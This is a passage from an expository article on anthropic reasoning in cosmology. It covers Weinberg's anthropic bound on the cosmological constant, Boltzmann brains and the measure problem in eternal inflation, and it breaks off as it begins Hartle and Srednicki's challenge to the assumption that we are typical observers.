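# Anthropic selection, Boltzmann brains and the measure problem in cosmology

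## Carter's anthropic principle and Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant

Anthropic selection is the effect by which observers can only find conditions that allow observers to exist. It explains why astronomers live on a planet even though most of space is nearly empty. The effect matters in cosmology because several current theories describe a universe far larger than the part we can see, with different conditions in different regions. Such a theory gives a range of values for a quantity such as the energy of empty space. To test it, physicists must work out which of those values an observer should expect to find.

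Two complications make anthropic reasoning hard. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many observers, and comparing infinite numbers of them requires a rule called a measure. Physicists disagree about which measure to use. Some theories also predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form through random fluctuations and have memories of a past that never happened. A simpler question to address first is what we can infer from the fact that we exist as observers.

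### Carter's two principles

Brandon Carter, in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), described the anthropic principle as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience" to Copernicus. Copernicus taught that we should not assume we are at the centre of the universe. Some cosmologists had extended this to claim that our situation cannot be privileged in any way, which Carter thought plainly false. Life needs particular temperatures and chemistry, and conditions in the universe vary across space and time, so observers will exist only in some places and at some times.

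Under Carter's weak principle, we must take into account that our location in the universe, in time as well as in space, has to be compatible with our existence. His strong principle is that the universe as a whole, including its physical constants, has to allow observers to arise at some point in its history.

The weak principle can help explain the age of the universe. Choose units in which the speed of light, Newton's constant and Planck's constant all equal 1, so that every quantity becomes a pure number. The mass of the proton, m_p, is then roughly 10⁻²⁰, and the age of the universe is roughly 10⁶⁰. To within a few powers of ten, the age is the inverse cube of the proton mass. The two have no obvious connection, and Paul Dirac and Pascual Jordan had tried to explain such coincidences by proposing that gravity changes strength as the universe ages. Robert Dicke gave a more modest explanation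 in 1961, and Carter built on it. Observers need heavy elements, which stars take time to make, so they cannot appear very early. Much later, few bright stars remain to warm them. The age that observers find should therefore be about the lifetime of an ordinary star.

Carter then estimated that lifetime from basic physics. A star's mass M is about m_p⁻². Dividing the energy equivalent of that mass by the rate at which the star radiates energy gives about e⁴(m_p/m_e)² · m_p⁻³, where m_e is the mass of the electron and e² ≈ 1/137 is the strength of the electric force. The factor multiplying m_p⁻³ is (1/137)² × 1830², or about 180. A star can release only about one percent of its mass as energy, which cancels most of that factor and leaves a lifetime of about m_p⁻³. The estimate is rough, but the coincidence it explains is also only approximate. The match holds during the period when observers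 exist, and gravity need not change to explain it.

The strong principle gives less satisfying predictions. Carter pointed out that if gravity were somewhat stronger, all ordinary stars would be blue and would carry their heat outward by radiation, without the convection found in red dwarfs. If planets form only around stars that have gone through a convective phase, which Carter called "highly speculative", a universe with stronger gravity would have no planets and presumably no observers. The principle would then predict that gravity is weak, but Carter thought a prediction of this sort could never fully satisfy a physicist, because a deeper theory might one day determine the strength of gravity directly. The prediction becomes an explanation only if one supposes a "world ensemble", a collection of universes with every combination of constants, of which only a "cognizable subset" contains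 observers.

Carter added, almost in passing, that if physicists could define probabilities over the ensemble, they could predict features that hold in most of the cognizable subset, not only those that hold in all of it.

### From a constraint to a probability

That step needs Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for changing one's mind in the light of evidence. Let P(T) be the prior, the probability one gives to a theory T before seeing the data D. Let P(D|T) be the likelihood, the probability that the theory gives to the data actually observed. Then

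P(T|D) = P(D|T) · P(T) / Σ P(D|T′) · P(T′),

where the sum runs over all the theories in contention. If two theories start out level, and the first gives the data a probability of 30% and the second 3%, the first ends up ten times as probable as the second.

The theorem also applies to the possible values of a constant within one theory. The prior for a value is the share of the ensemble that has it, and the datum is that someone exists to measure it. In *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, Vilenkin (1995) wrote the probability that a randomly chosen civilization finds a given set of constants as proportional to the number of universes with those constants times the average number of civilizations in each. If our civilization is typical, we should expect to find values near the maximum of that product.

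Vilenkin called the assumption of being typical the principle of mediocrity. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) later wrote that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to, unless we have evidence to the contrary. They defend this as a betting policy, because if everyone in the class bets this way, more of them win than lose. Their paper was partly an answer to the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who reject the policy. The principle of mediocrity counts against values that few observers would see, whereas Carter's principles rule out only what no observer could see. This makes it much more useful but also easier to dispute.

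### Weinberg's bound

The main test case is the cosmological constant, Λ, which is the energy density of empty space. A positive Λ speeds up the expansion of the universe. Crude estimates from particle physics put Λ some 120 orders of magnitude above the density of matter. Astronomers had detected no such energy, and until the late 1990s nearly all physicists expected some unknown mechanism to make Λ exactly zero.

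In 1987 Steven Weinberg asked how large Λ could be if galaxies are to form. Matter thins out as space expands, while Λ stays constant, so a positive Λ eventually dominates. The expansion is then too fast for gravity to collapse new clumps of matter. Astronomers had seen galaxies and quasars at a redshift of about 4, when the universe was a fifth of its present size and its matter was (1+4)³ = 125 times as dense as today. Λ cannot have dominated before then, so it is at most about 100 times the present density of matter.

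Other authors quote the bound as 200 or 550 times, depending on the redshift and on how they treat the collapse. The figure of 550 comes from *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, which also gives a lower limit of about minus one times the matter density. (A negative Λ pulls the universe back together, and too negative a value would do so too soon.)

This bound was an enormous improvement on a discrepancy of 120 orders of magnitude, but it was a poor forecast of the actual value. Dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, now makes up about 70% of the universe and matter about 30%, so Λ is roughly 2.3 times the matter density. If every positive value up to 550 times the matter density were equally likely, the chance of one that small would be 2.3/550, or 0.4%. The discovery of dwarf galaxies at still higher redshifts has since raised the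 bound and made the mismatch worse.

### The prediction as a procedure

The remedy was to ask which value of the cosmological constant most observers find, rather than which values barely allow galaxies to form. Garriga and Vilenkin's version of the calculation is as follows.

1. Decide what varies. They let Λ vary and hold every other constant at its observed value. The reference class, meaning the set of observers from which we treat ourselves as a random draw, is then all human-like observers who measure Λ in regions otherwise like ours.
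2. Find the share of space that has each value of Λ. They take this to be flat: equal intervals of Λ get equal shares.
3. Find the density of observers at each value. As a stand-in they use the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies at least as massive as a typical large one.
4. Multiply the two, scale the result so that the total probability is 1, and see where the observed value falls.

The third step carries most of the physics. The early universe was almost smooth, with faint ripples in its density. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998), used a simple model in which a ripple collapses only if its fractional excess density is greater than about 1.13 (Λ/ρ)^(1/3). Here ρ is the average density of matter at recombination, the time when the first atoms formed. A larger Λ demands a stronger ripple. The strengths follow a bell curve of width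 σ, so the fraction of matter that collapses is the area in the tail of the curve. The complementary error function, erfc, gives that area; it falls from 1 at zero towards 0. With a flat second step, the probability distribution for positive Λ is

P(Λ) = (√π/Λ₁) · erfc[(Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3)], with Λ₁ ≈ 2ρσ³.

Garriga and Vilenkin put Λ₁ at about three times the observed value. To find the chance of a positive value no larger than ours, write u = (Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3) and integrate from zero:

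P(≤Λ) = √π · u³ · erfc(u) + 1 − (1 + u²) · e^(−u²).

For our universe u³ = 1/3, so u ≈ 0.693 and erfc(u) ≈ 0.327. The first term is 0.193 and the rest add up to 0.084, for a total of about 28%. The median observer would find a value about 2.6 times ours, so our value is quite ordinary on these inputs.

Martel and colleagues, working before supernova measurements had settled the matter, got a lower figure of either 5% or 12%, depending on technical assumptions. The gap is not very surprising, because Λ₁ depends on the cube of σ. Doubling the size of the ripples multiplies Λ₁ by eight and cuts the 28% to about 5%. The relevant σ also depends on how large an object observers need in order to arise, which nobody knows. Small objects come from small-scale ripples, which are stronger, so σ is higher if observers can arise in small objects. Martel and colleagues calculated how large Λ would have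 to be for our universe to sit at the median. With a Hubble constant of 70 (the present expansion rate, in kilometres per second per megaparsec), it is about 12 times the matter density if a globular cluster of stars is enough, 6 times if observers need a large galaxy, and 4 times if they need a whole group of galaxies.

Garriga and Vilenkin reconstruct what a physicist could have predicted in the mid-1990s, when observations limited Λ to about four times the matter density. The distribution is nearly flat over that range, so the chance of a value below 0.2 times the matter density was about 5%. A physicist could therefore have predicted with 95% confidence that Λ was larger than that, at a time when most physicists thought it was zero. Vilenkin's 1995 lectures list "a non-negligible cosmological constant" as one of several expectations. Another was that the density ripples came either from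 defects in the early universe or from inflation of a kind that required rather elaborate models.

Garriga and Vilenkin also compare their distribution with the view that Λ has no further explanation and is equally likely to lie anywhere up to the large energies typical of particle physics. Their distribution gives the observed value a likelihood more than 10⁶⁰ times higher. This ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how poorly the alternative predicts the observed value. A theory that derived the observed value of Λ from first principles would do better than both.

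### Is the prior flat?

Weinberg argued for a flat prior because observers can exist only in a range of Λ that is tiny by the standards of particle physics. Almost any smooth prior is nearly constant over so narrow a range, unless something special happens at Λ = 0, and no known physics singles out zero. Martel and colleagues compare Λ = 0 to zero Fahrenheit in the distribution of temperatures in the Antarctic ice. That distribution should fall to nothing at zero Celsius, where ice melts, but there is no reason to expect anything remarkable at zero Fahrenheit.

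Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant* (1999), showed that the argument can fail. Suppose that what we take for Λ is the energy of a field that varies slowly from place to place, and that inflation, the burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, leaves every value of the field equally common. The share of space with a given energy is then inversely proportional to the slope of the energy curve there. The slope has to be tiny, or the energy would visibly change with time. The small range of energies that permits observers therefore covers an enormous range of field values, and there is no reason for the slope to stay constant over all of it. A simple parabola gives a flat prior, but a curve with regular bumps, like a washboard, generally does not. In models where the lowest possible energy is exactly zero, the prior can favour small values, which improves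 the fit to observation.

By 2007 the same authors were defending the flat distribution. They argued that it can be calculated from a definite model of the multiverse, so it is not a prior in the usual sense of a starting opinion, and that in some models the calculation gives a flat result. That is a fair reply, but it makes the prediction only as good as the model, and Weinberg's argument was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

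Recent work on star formation has made the choice of prior more important. *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant with a realistic galaxy formation model* (2016) does not require a large galaxy, assumes that the number of observers is proportional to the mass of stars, and finds a 6.7% chance of a value as low as ours. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, followed star formation into the indefinite future for values of Λ from zero to 100,000 times the observed one. The share of ordinary matter that eventually turns into stars peaks at about 27% when Λ is near a tenth of the observed value, and is 23% in our universe. It declines slowly at higher values, dropping below 5% only when Λ is more than 100 times ours. Large galaxies are rare in such universes, but the clumps of matter that do form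 keep making stars efficiently for a very long time.

With a flat prior, that slow decline weakens Weinberg's argument, because the median is 539 times the observed value and the chance of a value as low as ours is 0.5%. Both studies use a flat prior and count stars, so most of the gap between 6.7% and 0.5% must come from how they model star formation. Sorini and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include the jets from black holes that shut down star formation in big galaxies. Adding them might suppress star formation at high Λ and raise the chance. They also try a prior that is flat in the energy scale behind Λ, which makes the prior on Λ proportional to Λ^(−3/4) and raises the chance to 39%. They know of no good reason to adopt this prior, and choosing it because it gives the right answer would not test Weinberg's argument.

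Their model also undercuts the claim, often made alongside the prediction, that selection explains why Λ overtook matter at about the time the Sun formed. Garriga and Vilenkin argued in 1999 that most observers live not long after their galaxies form, and that there are no galaxies where Λ takes over much earlier. Sorini and colleagues find that with Λ at 100 times its observed value, half of all stars would have formed by about 20 billion years, when Λ would already outweigh matter by a factor of about 10¹⁴. On their figures, selection does not produce the coincidence in general.

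### Smolin's criticism

Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), accepts Dicke's argument about the age of the universe but rejects most of what came after it. He says that observers play no part in Weinberg's original bound. We see that the universe is full of galaxies, and known physics implies that a very large Λ would have prevented them, so a robot could reach the same bound. If Λ had turned out to be far above it, astronomers would have re-examined their theory of galaxy formation rather than given up the multiverse.

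This seems logically right, but it does not explain why Λ is small, which the ensemble is meant to explain. It also does not affect the later calculation, which depends on our being typical. If Λ had been a hundred times smaller than it is, Garriga and Vilenkin's formula would have given only about a 0.5% chance of a value that small.

Smolin objects to the later calculation for a different reason, which is that its answer depends on the ensemble. If the size of the early ripples varies as well as Λ, galaxies can form at much larger values of Λ, because stronger ripples collapse sooner, before Λ dominates the expansion. Smolin cites calculations by Graesser, Hsu, Jenkins and Wise in which this lowers the chance of a value as low as ours from about 10% to about one in ten thousand. Smolin adds that any theory in which the constants vary would very likely make the ripples vary too, since their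 size depends on the details of inflation.

Martel and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their distribution is the probability of Λ given that the other constants take the values we observe, which is legitimate to calculate because we have measured the ripples. But a full test of a multiverse theory has to multiply it by the probability of ripples of the observed size under that theory, so a 28% probability for Λ does not save the theory if such ripples are very improbable.

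Smolin also doubts that the principle of mediocrity is reliable. Most people do not live in the most populous country or the largest city, and everyone is typical of some groups and untypical of others, so the principle is empty until someone specifies the group. Rafael Sorkin had also got the size of Λ about right, using an approach to quantum gravity unrelated to Weinberg's argument.

### Is it a constant at all?

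All of these calculations treat dark energy as constant, or as changing too slowly to notice. Since 2024 there has been some doubt about this, mainly because of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that measures the expansion of the universe using a regular pattern in the spacing of galaxies. In 2025 its second set of results, combined with data from supernovae and the cosmic microwave background (radiation from the early universe), disagreed with a constant Λ at 4.2σ. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that improved supernova data have since reduced this to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, which they translate into odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. This is well short of the 5σ that physicists usually require for a discovery.

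A table in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) shows that the corrections lowered the significance for two of the supernova collections and raised it, from 2.8σ to 3.2σ, for the third. DESI and the microwave background give 3.1σ without any supernovae, so supernova errors alone cannot account for the whole signal. In the best-fitting models, however, dark energy grew denser for a time and then thinner, which the simplest theories of a changing field do not allow.

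The acceleration itself is much less in doubt. Herold, Addison and Riess (2026), in *Model-independent and reconstruction-free evidence for cosmic acceleration from DESI baryon acoustic oscillations*, find evidence for it at between 2.4σ and 4.1σ using only DESI's baryon acoustic oscillation measurements. They assume that space is flat but make no assumptions about gravity or what the universe contains. Supernovae provide further evidence for the acceleration.

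If dark energy does change, cosmologists would need to restate Weinberg's argument in terms of a field, much as Garriga and Vilenkin tried to do in 1999. The distant future would also be different. In the model of changing dark energy that Lahav and Shah use as an illustration, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years and the expansion keeps slowing. With a true constant, the expansion rate levels off at about 59 kilometres per second per megaparsec, distant galaxies pass out of view, and the universe approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and expands for ever.

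## Counting Boltzmann brains and the measure problem

Boltzmann brains form extremely rarely, but if de Sitter space lasts forever and produces them at a steady rate, they will eventually outnumber everyone who evolved on a planet, no matter how low that rate is.

### From Boltzmann to the accelerating universe

Ludwig Boltzmann came close to this idea in the 1890s while defending his account of the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that the entropy of a closed system does not fall. He treated entropy as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike from outside. Disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones, so a gas nearly always becomes more disordered, though occasionally it becomes more ordered by chance. The probability that entropy drops by an amount ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), which is negligible for anything with many particles.

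Ernst Zermelo objected that a mechanical system with a limited range of states must eventually return close to where it started, so its entropy cannot rise forever. In one of his replies, which he credited to his old assistant Dr Schuetz, Boltzmann proposed that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and dead, and that we live in a region about the size of a galaxy where entropy happens to have dipped, because life is possible only in such regions. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls this arguably the first application of the anthropic principle in modern science.

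Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931. Small dips in entropy are exponentially more common than large ones, so if a universe of chance fluctuations contains mathematical physicists, it should contain as little other order as possible. Richard Feynman later argued that if our surroundings were a fluctuation, we should find a mess whenever we look at a new part of the sky, but we do not.

For most of the twentieth century the problem seemed to have gone away, because an expanding universe would either collapse long before any brain could form by chance or thin out until nothing remained to make one from. The discovery of accelerating expansion in 1998 revived the problem. De Sitter space has a horizon, and light from beyond it can never reach us. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that a detector inside such a horizon would register faint heat radiation. The far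 future therefore looks rather like Boltzmann's eternal warm gas. In 2002 Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind warned that most observers in such a universe would see a world unlike ours. Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo applied the argument to the smallest fluctuation that can think, which they named the Boltzmann brain.

### Carroll's count

Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each with the volume of our observable universe. Universe A lasts 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of our own. Universe B lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds, about how long a system with the entropy of our de Sitter horizon would take to return to its starting state.

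1. Count the ordinary observers. There are about 10²⁴ stars. If only Earth is inhabited, the total is about 10¹¹, the number of people who have ever lived. A very generous 10¹⁰⁰ observers per star gives 10¹²⁴. The number is the same in both universes, because ordinary observers live only in the aftermath of the Big Bang.
2. Find what a brain costs in entropy. Carroll treats de Sitter space as a gas of photons and gravitons at a temperature of about 10⁻³³ electronvolts. Each particle carries roughly that much energy and one unit of entropy. A brain with 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, at about 10⁹ electronvolts each, uses up some 10⁶⁶ of these particles, so ΔS is about 10⁶⁶.
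3. Turn the cost into a rate, which is about e^(−10⁶⁶).
4. Multiply by volume and time. For universe A these contribute a factor of about 10⁹⁶ in cubic metres and seconds. That is only e^221, so the expected number of brains is still about e^(−10⁶⁶), or effectively none. For universe B the number is e^(10¹²² − 10⁶⁶), which is indistinguishable from e^(10¹²²).

A brain with that many protons and neutrons would weigh about a gram, but a more realistic brain gives the same result. Don Page (2006), in *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions*, gets an exponent of about 10⁶⁹ for a one-kilogram brain that forms from the heat of de Sitter space, 10⁵⁰ for one that need only last a tenth of a second, and 10⁴² for one that exists just long enough to have the right structure. All of these are far above 221 and far below 10¹²², so universe A has no Boltzmann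 brains, while almost all observers in universe B are Boltzmann brains. The definition of a brain would matter only if the exponent for the universe's lifetime fell among these values, which can happen when empty space is unstable.

On a planet warmed by a star, evolution is much more likely than chance to make a brain. But in a universe that has already reached equilibrium, the planet and the star would also have to form by chance, which would require a far larger decrease in entropy than forming a single brain.

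*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that the usual comparison of states with and without isolated brains relies on a weighting that does not change with time and ignores how gravity makes the universe evolve. With a weighting that includes gravity, brains should be much more likely to form in star systems than as fluctuations in a smooth early universe. This is a stronger reply to Eddington's comparison than to Carroll's, which concerns how often brains form in the distant future.

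### Eternal inflation and ratios of infinities

Carroll's two universes are finite, but ours may be infinite. A vacuum here means a state that empty space can settle into, with its own energy density and particle physics. A false vacuum is one that can decay into a vacuum of lower energy. The decay starts in a tiny bubble, which grows at nearly the speed of light. If the false vacuum has positive energy, the space between the bubbles expands, and if it expands fast enough, the bubbles never fill it. The false vacuum then keeps growing and producing bubbles for ever. This process is called eternal inflation, and each bubble is called a "pocket universe".

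Bousso (2012) points out in *New Scale Factor Measure* that a single long-lived vacuum with positive energy is enough for every possible event to occur infinitely many times. Our own vacuum qualifies unless it decays within a few billion years. Such a universe contains infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

The ratio of two infinite numbers depends on the order in which one counts. If we count the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If we instead keep taking two odd numbers and then one even number, a third of them are even, although both lists contain every number exactly once. A measure defines a ratio by counting what lies before a cutoff, then moving the cutoff later and later until the ratio stops changing.

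The choice of cutoff matters a great deal when space grows exponentially, because most of the pockets that exist at any moment formed only recently. Suppose the false vacuum grows in volume as e^(3Ht), where H is its expansion rate, and two kinds of pocket form equally often, but observers take longer to appear in the second kind by a time δ. At any cutoff, the number of pockets of the second kind old enough to have observers is e^(−3Hδ) times the number of the first kind. Choosing a later cutoff does not change this ratio, but measuring the delay by how much space has expanded, instead of in seconds, does.

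Specifying the observer in more detail does not help. Bousso notes that the past of any event contains a finite amount of information, so infinitely many places in an eternally inflating universe have exactly the same past.

### What the measures predict

The simplest cutoff is proper time, the time that a clock carried along with the expansion would show. H is enormous during inflation, so even a short delay δ makes e^(−3Hδ) tiny. Almost all observers then live as early as possible, in a universe much hotter than ours. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008), in *Properties of the scale factor measure*, regard this "youngness problem" as fatal because the measure gives our observations a probability of zero.

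The pocket-based measure, which Vilenkin helped to devise, avoids a cutoff in time. It multiplies the fraction of all bubbles that are of a given type by the number of observers in a fixed comoving volume inside such a bubble, meaning a region that expands along with space. Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel objected in 2006 that this leads to a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains. A comoving volume in de Sitter space grows without limit, so it contains infinitely many brains but only a finite number of ordinary observers.

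Vilenkin, in *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* (2006), agreed that the original prescription gave meaningless infinities. He proposed subtracting the steady rate at which de Sitter space produces observers and counting only those who arise from processes out of equilibrium. A lone brain then counts as a separate fluctuation, as a bubble does, but it has a weight of one, while a bubble suited to life has infinitely many observers and so an infinite weight. The distinction has some physical basis, but Vilenkin introduced it to remove the brains. It does not seem to have settled the matter even for him. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008), which he wrote with De Simone, Guth and others, still lists Boltzmann brains as an apparent problem for the pocket-based measure and adds that this measure favours extreme values for the size of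 the early density ripples.

De Simone and colleagues prefer the scale-factor cutoff, which stops the count when space has expanded by a given factor. When time is measured by this expansion, every vacuum grows at nearly the same rate. A pocket that expands more before its observers appear has more room for them, but fewer such pockets are old enough to count. The two effects cancel, which removes the youngness problem.

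The cutoff also gives a finite ratio of brains to ordinary observers. In a typical vacuum, the number of brains is proportional to its volume times the rate at which brains form there. Ordinary observers live soon after a bubble forms, so their number is proportional to the rate at which new bubbles of that vacuum appear. In the long run new bubbles replace what decays, so this second rate is the volume times the decay rate. The volume cancels, leaving

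(Boltzmann brains) / (ordinary observers) ≈ (rate of brain formation) / (rate of vacuum decay).

Each vacuum must therefore decay faster than it produces Boltzmann brains. The slowest-decaying vacuum must meet a stricter condition because it fills nearly all of space. The other vacua form from it through extremely rare jumps to higher energy, and Boltzmann brains must form in it even more rarely than those jumps occur. In practice, it must be unable to produce them at all. De Simone and colleagues think this is plausible because that vacuum probably has too little energy and too much symmetry for complex structures.

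Whether the condition holds depends on what counts as a brain. For one class of string-theory models, De Simone and colleagues cite calculations that put the decay rate at e^(−10²²) or faster. A brain built like ours forms at no more than about e^(−10⁵¹) even in a favourable vacuum, so the condition holds easily. It might fail if any device with enough memory can have our thoughts. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons each one reaches takes some 37 bits, for a total of nearly 10¹⁶ bits. If matter could store information at the theoretical limit, such a device might form at e^(−10¹⁶), far faster than the guaranteed rate of decay. De Simone and colleagues know of no realistic system that could do this, and conclude that "the situation remains uncertain."

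String theory may have 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, and a single one that breaks the rule could produce enough Boltzmann brains to outnumber all other observers. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, remark that if each unexplored vacuum has a 50% chance of obeying the rule, the chance that they all do is exponentially small. But the 50% only reflects our ignorance, and the chances are not independent if one mechanism makes all the vacua decay.

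They also show that the scale-factor cutoff is the only one in a continuous family of cutoffs that avoids both the youngness problem and the Boltzmann brain problem. The cutoffs in this family differ in how much weight they give to rapid expansion. Those on one side of the scale-factor cutoff all have the youngness problem, while on the other side most life arises in cold empty space, as Boltzmann brains do.

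The causal patch counts only what lies within the finite region that a single observer could affect or be affected by, so the infinities do not arise. The causal diamond is a closely related version. The causal patch has the same basic condition as the scale-factor cutoff, that vacua must decay faster than they make brains, but its predictions depend on how the universe began. If it began as Hartle and Hawking proposed, the causal patch too has a severe Boltzmann brain problem.

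The two measures differ more sharply over the cosmological constant. A large Λ soon carries most galaxies out of an observer's patch, so the causal patch favours a Λ that begins to dominate the expansion at about the time when observers exist. Bousso and colleagues report that the observed value is close to the middle of the resulting distribution, even if the size of the early ripples also varies. This would explain the coincidence in timing, which selection alone does not explain according to Sorini and colleagues' figures. Bousso restricts the claim to positive values of Λ.

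The scale-factor result depends on how one treats collapsing regions. Our galaxy stopped expanding long ago, and "time" as measured by expansion runs backwards in collapsing matter. The prediction for Λ agrees very well with observation if one ignores collapse, but Bousso and colleagues find that the favoured Λ can be up to 5,000 times too large under the rule for collapsing regions that De Simone and colleagues had proposed earlier. The mismatch gets worse if the ripples can also vary, because a universe with ripples three times as strong and a Λ 27 times as large is 729 times as probable. This is a more severe form of Smolin's objection to Weinberg's argument. De Simone and colleagues mention other ways to treat collapse, but admit that none looks more plausible than the rest.

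### What passing the test is worth

Nobody can yet derive the right measure from a fundamental theory, so Bousso and colleagues argue for proposing simple measures and discarding those that conflict with observation. Checking whether a measure avoids Boltzmann brains works well for ruling measures out, but passing this test is much weaker evidence that a measure is right. The remaining measures all give a probability close to 1 to our being ordinary observers, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Physicists also adjusted some of these measures to pass the test, as Vilenkin did with the pocket-based measure.

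Passing also depends on an assumption about decay rates. De Simone and colleagues point out that anyone who trusts the scale-factor cutoff could infer from it that every vacuum decays faster than brains can form. If string theorists could calculate the decay rates independently, this would be a risky prediction and real support for the measure. Until then, someone who likes the measure can assume that the rates are high enough.

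The value of Λ is a better test, since a measure can easily predict the wrong value. The causal patch measure does well on this test, and it was motivated by puzzles about black holes rather than by cosmology. But the value of Λ was already known, so this success is less impressive than a prediction made in advance.

Linde and Noorbala propose a test that needs no astronomical data. They take a model in which inflation is eternal, change it gradually until inflation is no longer eternal, and see whether a measure's predictions also change gradually. The predictions of the proper-time and scale-factor measures jump. The causal-diamond measure passes only if the later stage of inflation is long enough. Only the "stationary" measure, which starts the clock separately for each process once that process has reached steady growth, passes without that condition. Linde and Noorbala do not claim that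 a jump refutes a measure, and it is hard to see why it should, since an infinite universe differs from a finite one in other ways.

### Page's argument for early decay

If our own vacuum decays soon enough, brains will have no time to form. Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, calculated how soon that would have to be. Let A be the number of bubbles that form per unit of volume and time. A place survives only if no bubble has formed anywhere in its past. In de Sitter space that past grows by about 4π/(3H³) per unit of time, so the surviving fraction of space falls as e^(−4πAt/(3H³)). The volume of space meanwhile grows as e^(3Ht). The total room for brains stays finite only if the decay beats the growth, which requires

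A > 9H⁴/(4π).

With 1/H at about 16 billion years, this means at least one bubble per region of spacetime about 18 billion years on each side. At the slowest decay rate the data of the time allowed, the universe would have a half-life of 19 billion years from now. The present risk would be about one in a billion per century, and a bubble would arrive without warning.

Page was uncomfortable with the result. Selection can explain why decay is not much faster, since observers could not exist if it were. But it cannot explain why decay is not slower, since a longer-lived universe would still have observers. The required rate looks like an unexplained coincidence. If dark energy is weakening, as some DESI analyses hint, the argument may not apply, although Page thought that a slowly changing field would need fine-tuning of its own.

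The conclusion also depends heavily on the measure. Page counts observers in a fixed comoving volume, as the original pocket-based measure does. With the scale-factor cutoff, our vacuum need only decay faster than it produces Boltzmann brains, which it does at a rate of perhaps e^(−10⁶⁹), so it could last for an extremely long time. In his follow-up, *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?*, Page concedes that if the prediction is wrong, the cause may be our poor understanding of the measure.

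### Whether anything happens in empty space

All of these calculations assume that de Sitter space fluctuates. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that it usually does not. In a vacuum, a quantity such as the strength of a field has no definite value, and repeated measurements would give scattered results. This scatter is one of several things physicists call a "quantum fluctuation", but it does not mean that the field changes while nobody measures it. The quantum state of the de Sitter vacuum is stationary, meaning it does not change with time.

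A detector in that vacuum would click, but only if it started out of equilibrium, and the vacuum contains no such detectors. A Boltzmann brain needs an actual process in which entropy falls, which cannot occur in a state that never changes. Our universe is not in that state yet, but as it expands, the remaining disturbances leave through the horizon and each region approaches it exponentially fast. Some brains might form during this process, but their number would be finite and probably small.

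If this is right, it also affects eternal inflation. A settled vacuum would not jump to one of higher energy, and the scale-factor calculation relies on such jumps to fill the other vacua. But vacua would still decay to lower energy, and a false vacuum that decays slowly would still grow for ever, so the measure problem would remain.

The argument depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Boddy and colleagues use the many-worlds interpretation, in which only the quantum state exists. Carroll describes an objection based on work by Seth Lloyd, that the same stationary state can be written as a set of alternative histories that do not interfere with one another, and that many events occur in some of them. If that is enough for a brain to exist, then brains exist in almost any cosmology, even in empty space with no cosmological constant and zero temperature. Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel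 raised a different objection, that a region can look stationary when considered alone and still contain changing observers if its contents are correlated in the right way with what lies outside. Carroll thinks it unlikely that the universe evolves into such a state, but says that both objections deserve more study.

Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka (2015), in *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations*, note that supporters of many-worlds disagree about whether anything happens in a stationary state. Goldstein et al. prefer Bohmian mechanics, in which particles or fields always have definite configurations and the quantum state guides their motion. One can then work out whether the matter ever forms a brain. They argue that in natural models it does not, or at least not often.

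Boddy and colleagues allow that their argument fails if the disturbances have nowhere to go. Some physicists think that the region inside our horizon is a complete system, with everything outside it encoded on the horizon, and that it has a finite number of independent quantum states, about e^(10¹²²). Disturbances would then come back, and brains would form repeatedly. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had this picture in mind. The brains might still be avoidable if space can also decay to a vacuum with Λ = 0, as string theory suggests, because the full system would then have infinitely many states.

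*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) proposes a solution for the finite case in which the universe repeats itself exactly. The paper identifies a loophole in Eddington's premise that small fluctuations are much more common than large ones. A typical observer in this universe lives after an orderly Big Bang. The cycle has to be special, however, because a finite quantum system ordinarily spends almost all of its time near equilibrium.

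## Whether to reason as a typical observer

A measure gives ratios, such as the number of Boltzmann brains for each ordinary observer. Such a ratio is evidence for or against a theory only if it changes the likelihood of our data. Under Vilenkin's principle of mediocrity it does, because if a theory predicts that 1% of observers see what we see, our data have a likelihood of 1% under that theory. Hartle and Srednicki think it is a mistake to calculate the likelihood this way.

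### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, compare two theories about how intelligent life develops. Theory A predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, who far outnumber humans because Jupiter is much larger than Earth. Theory B predicts no such beings. Nobody has looked for them, and Hartle and Srednicki ask whether the fact that we are human counts against theory A.

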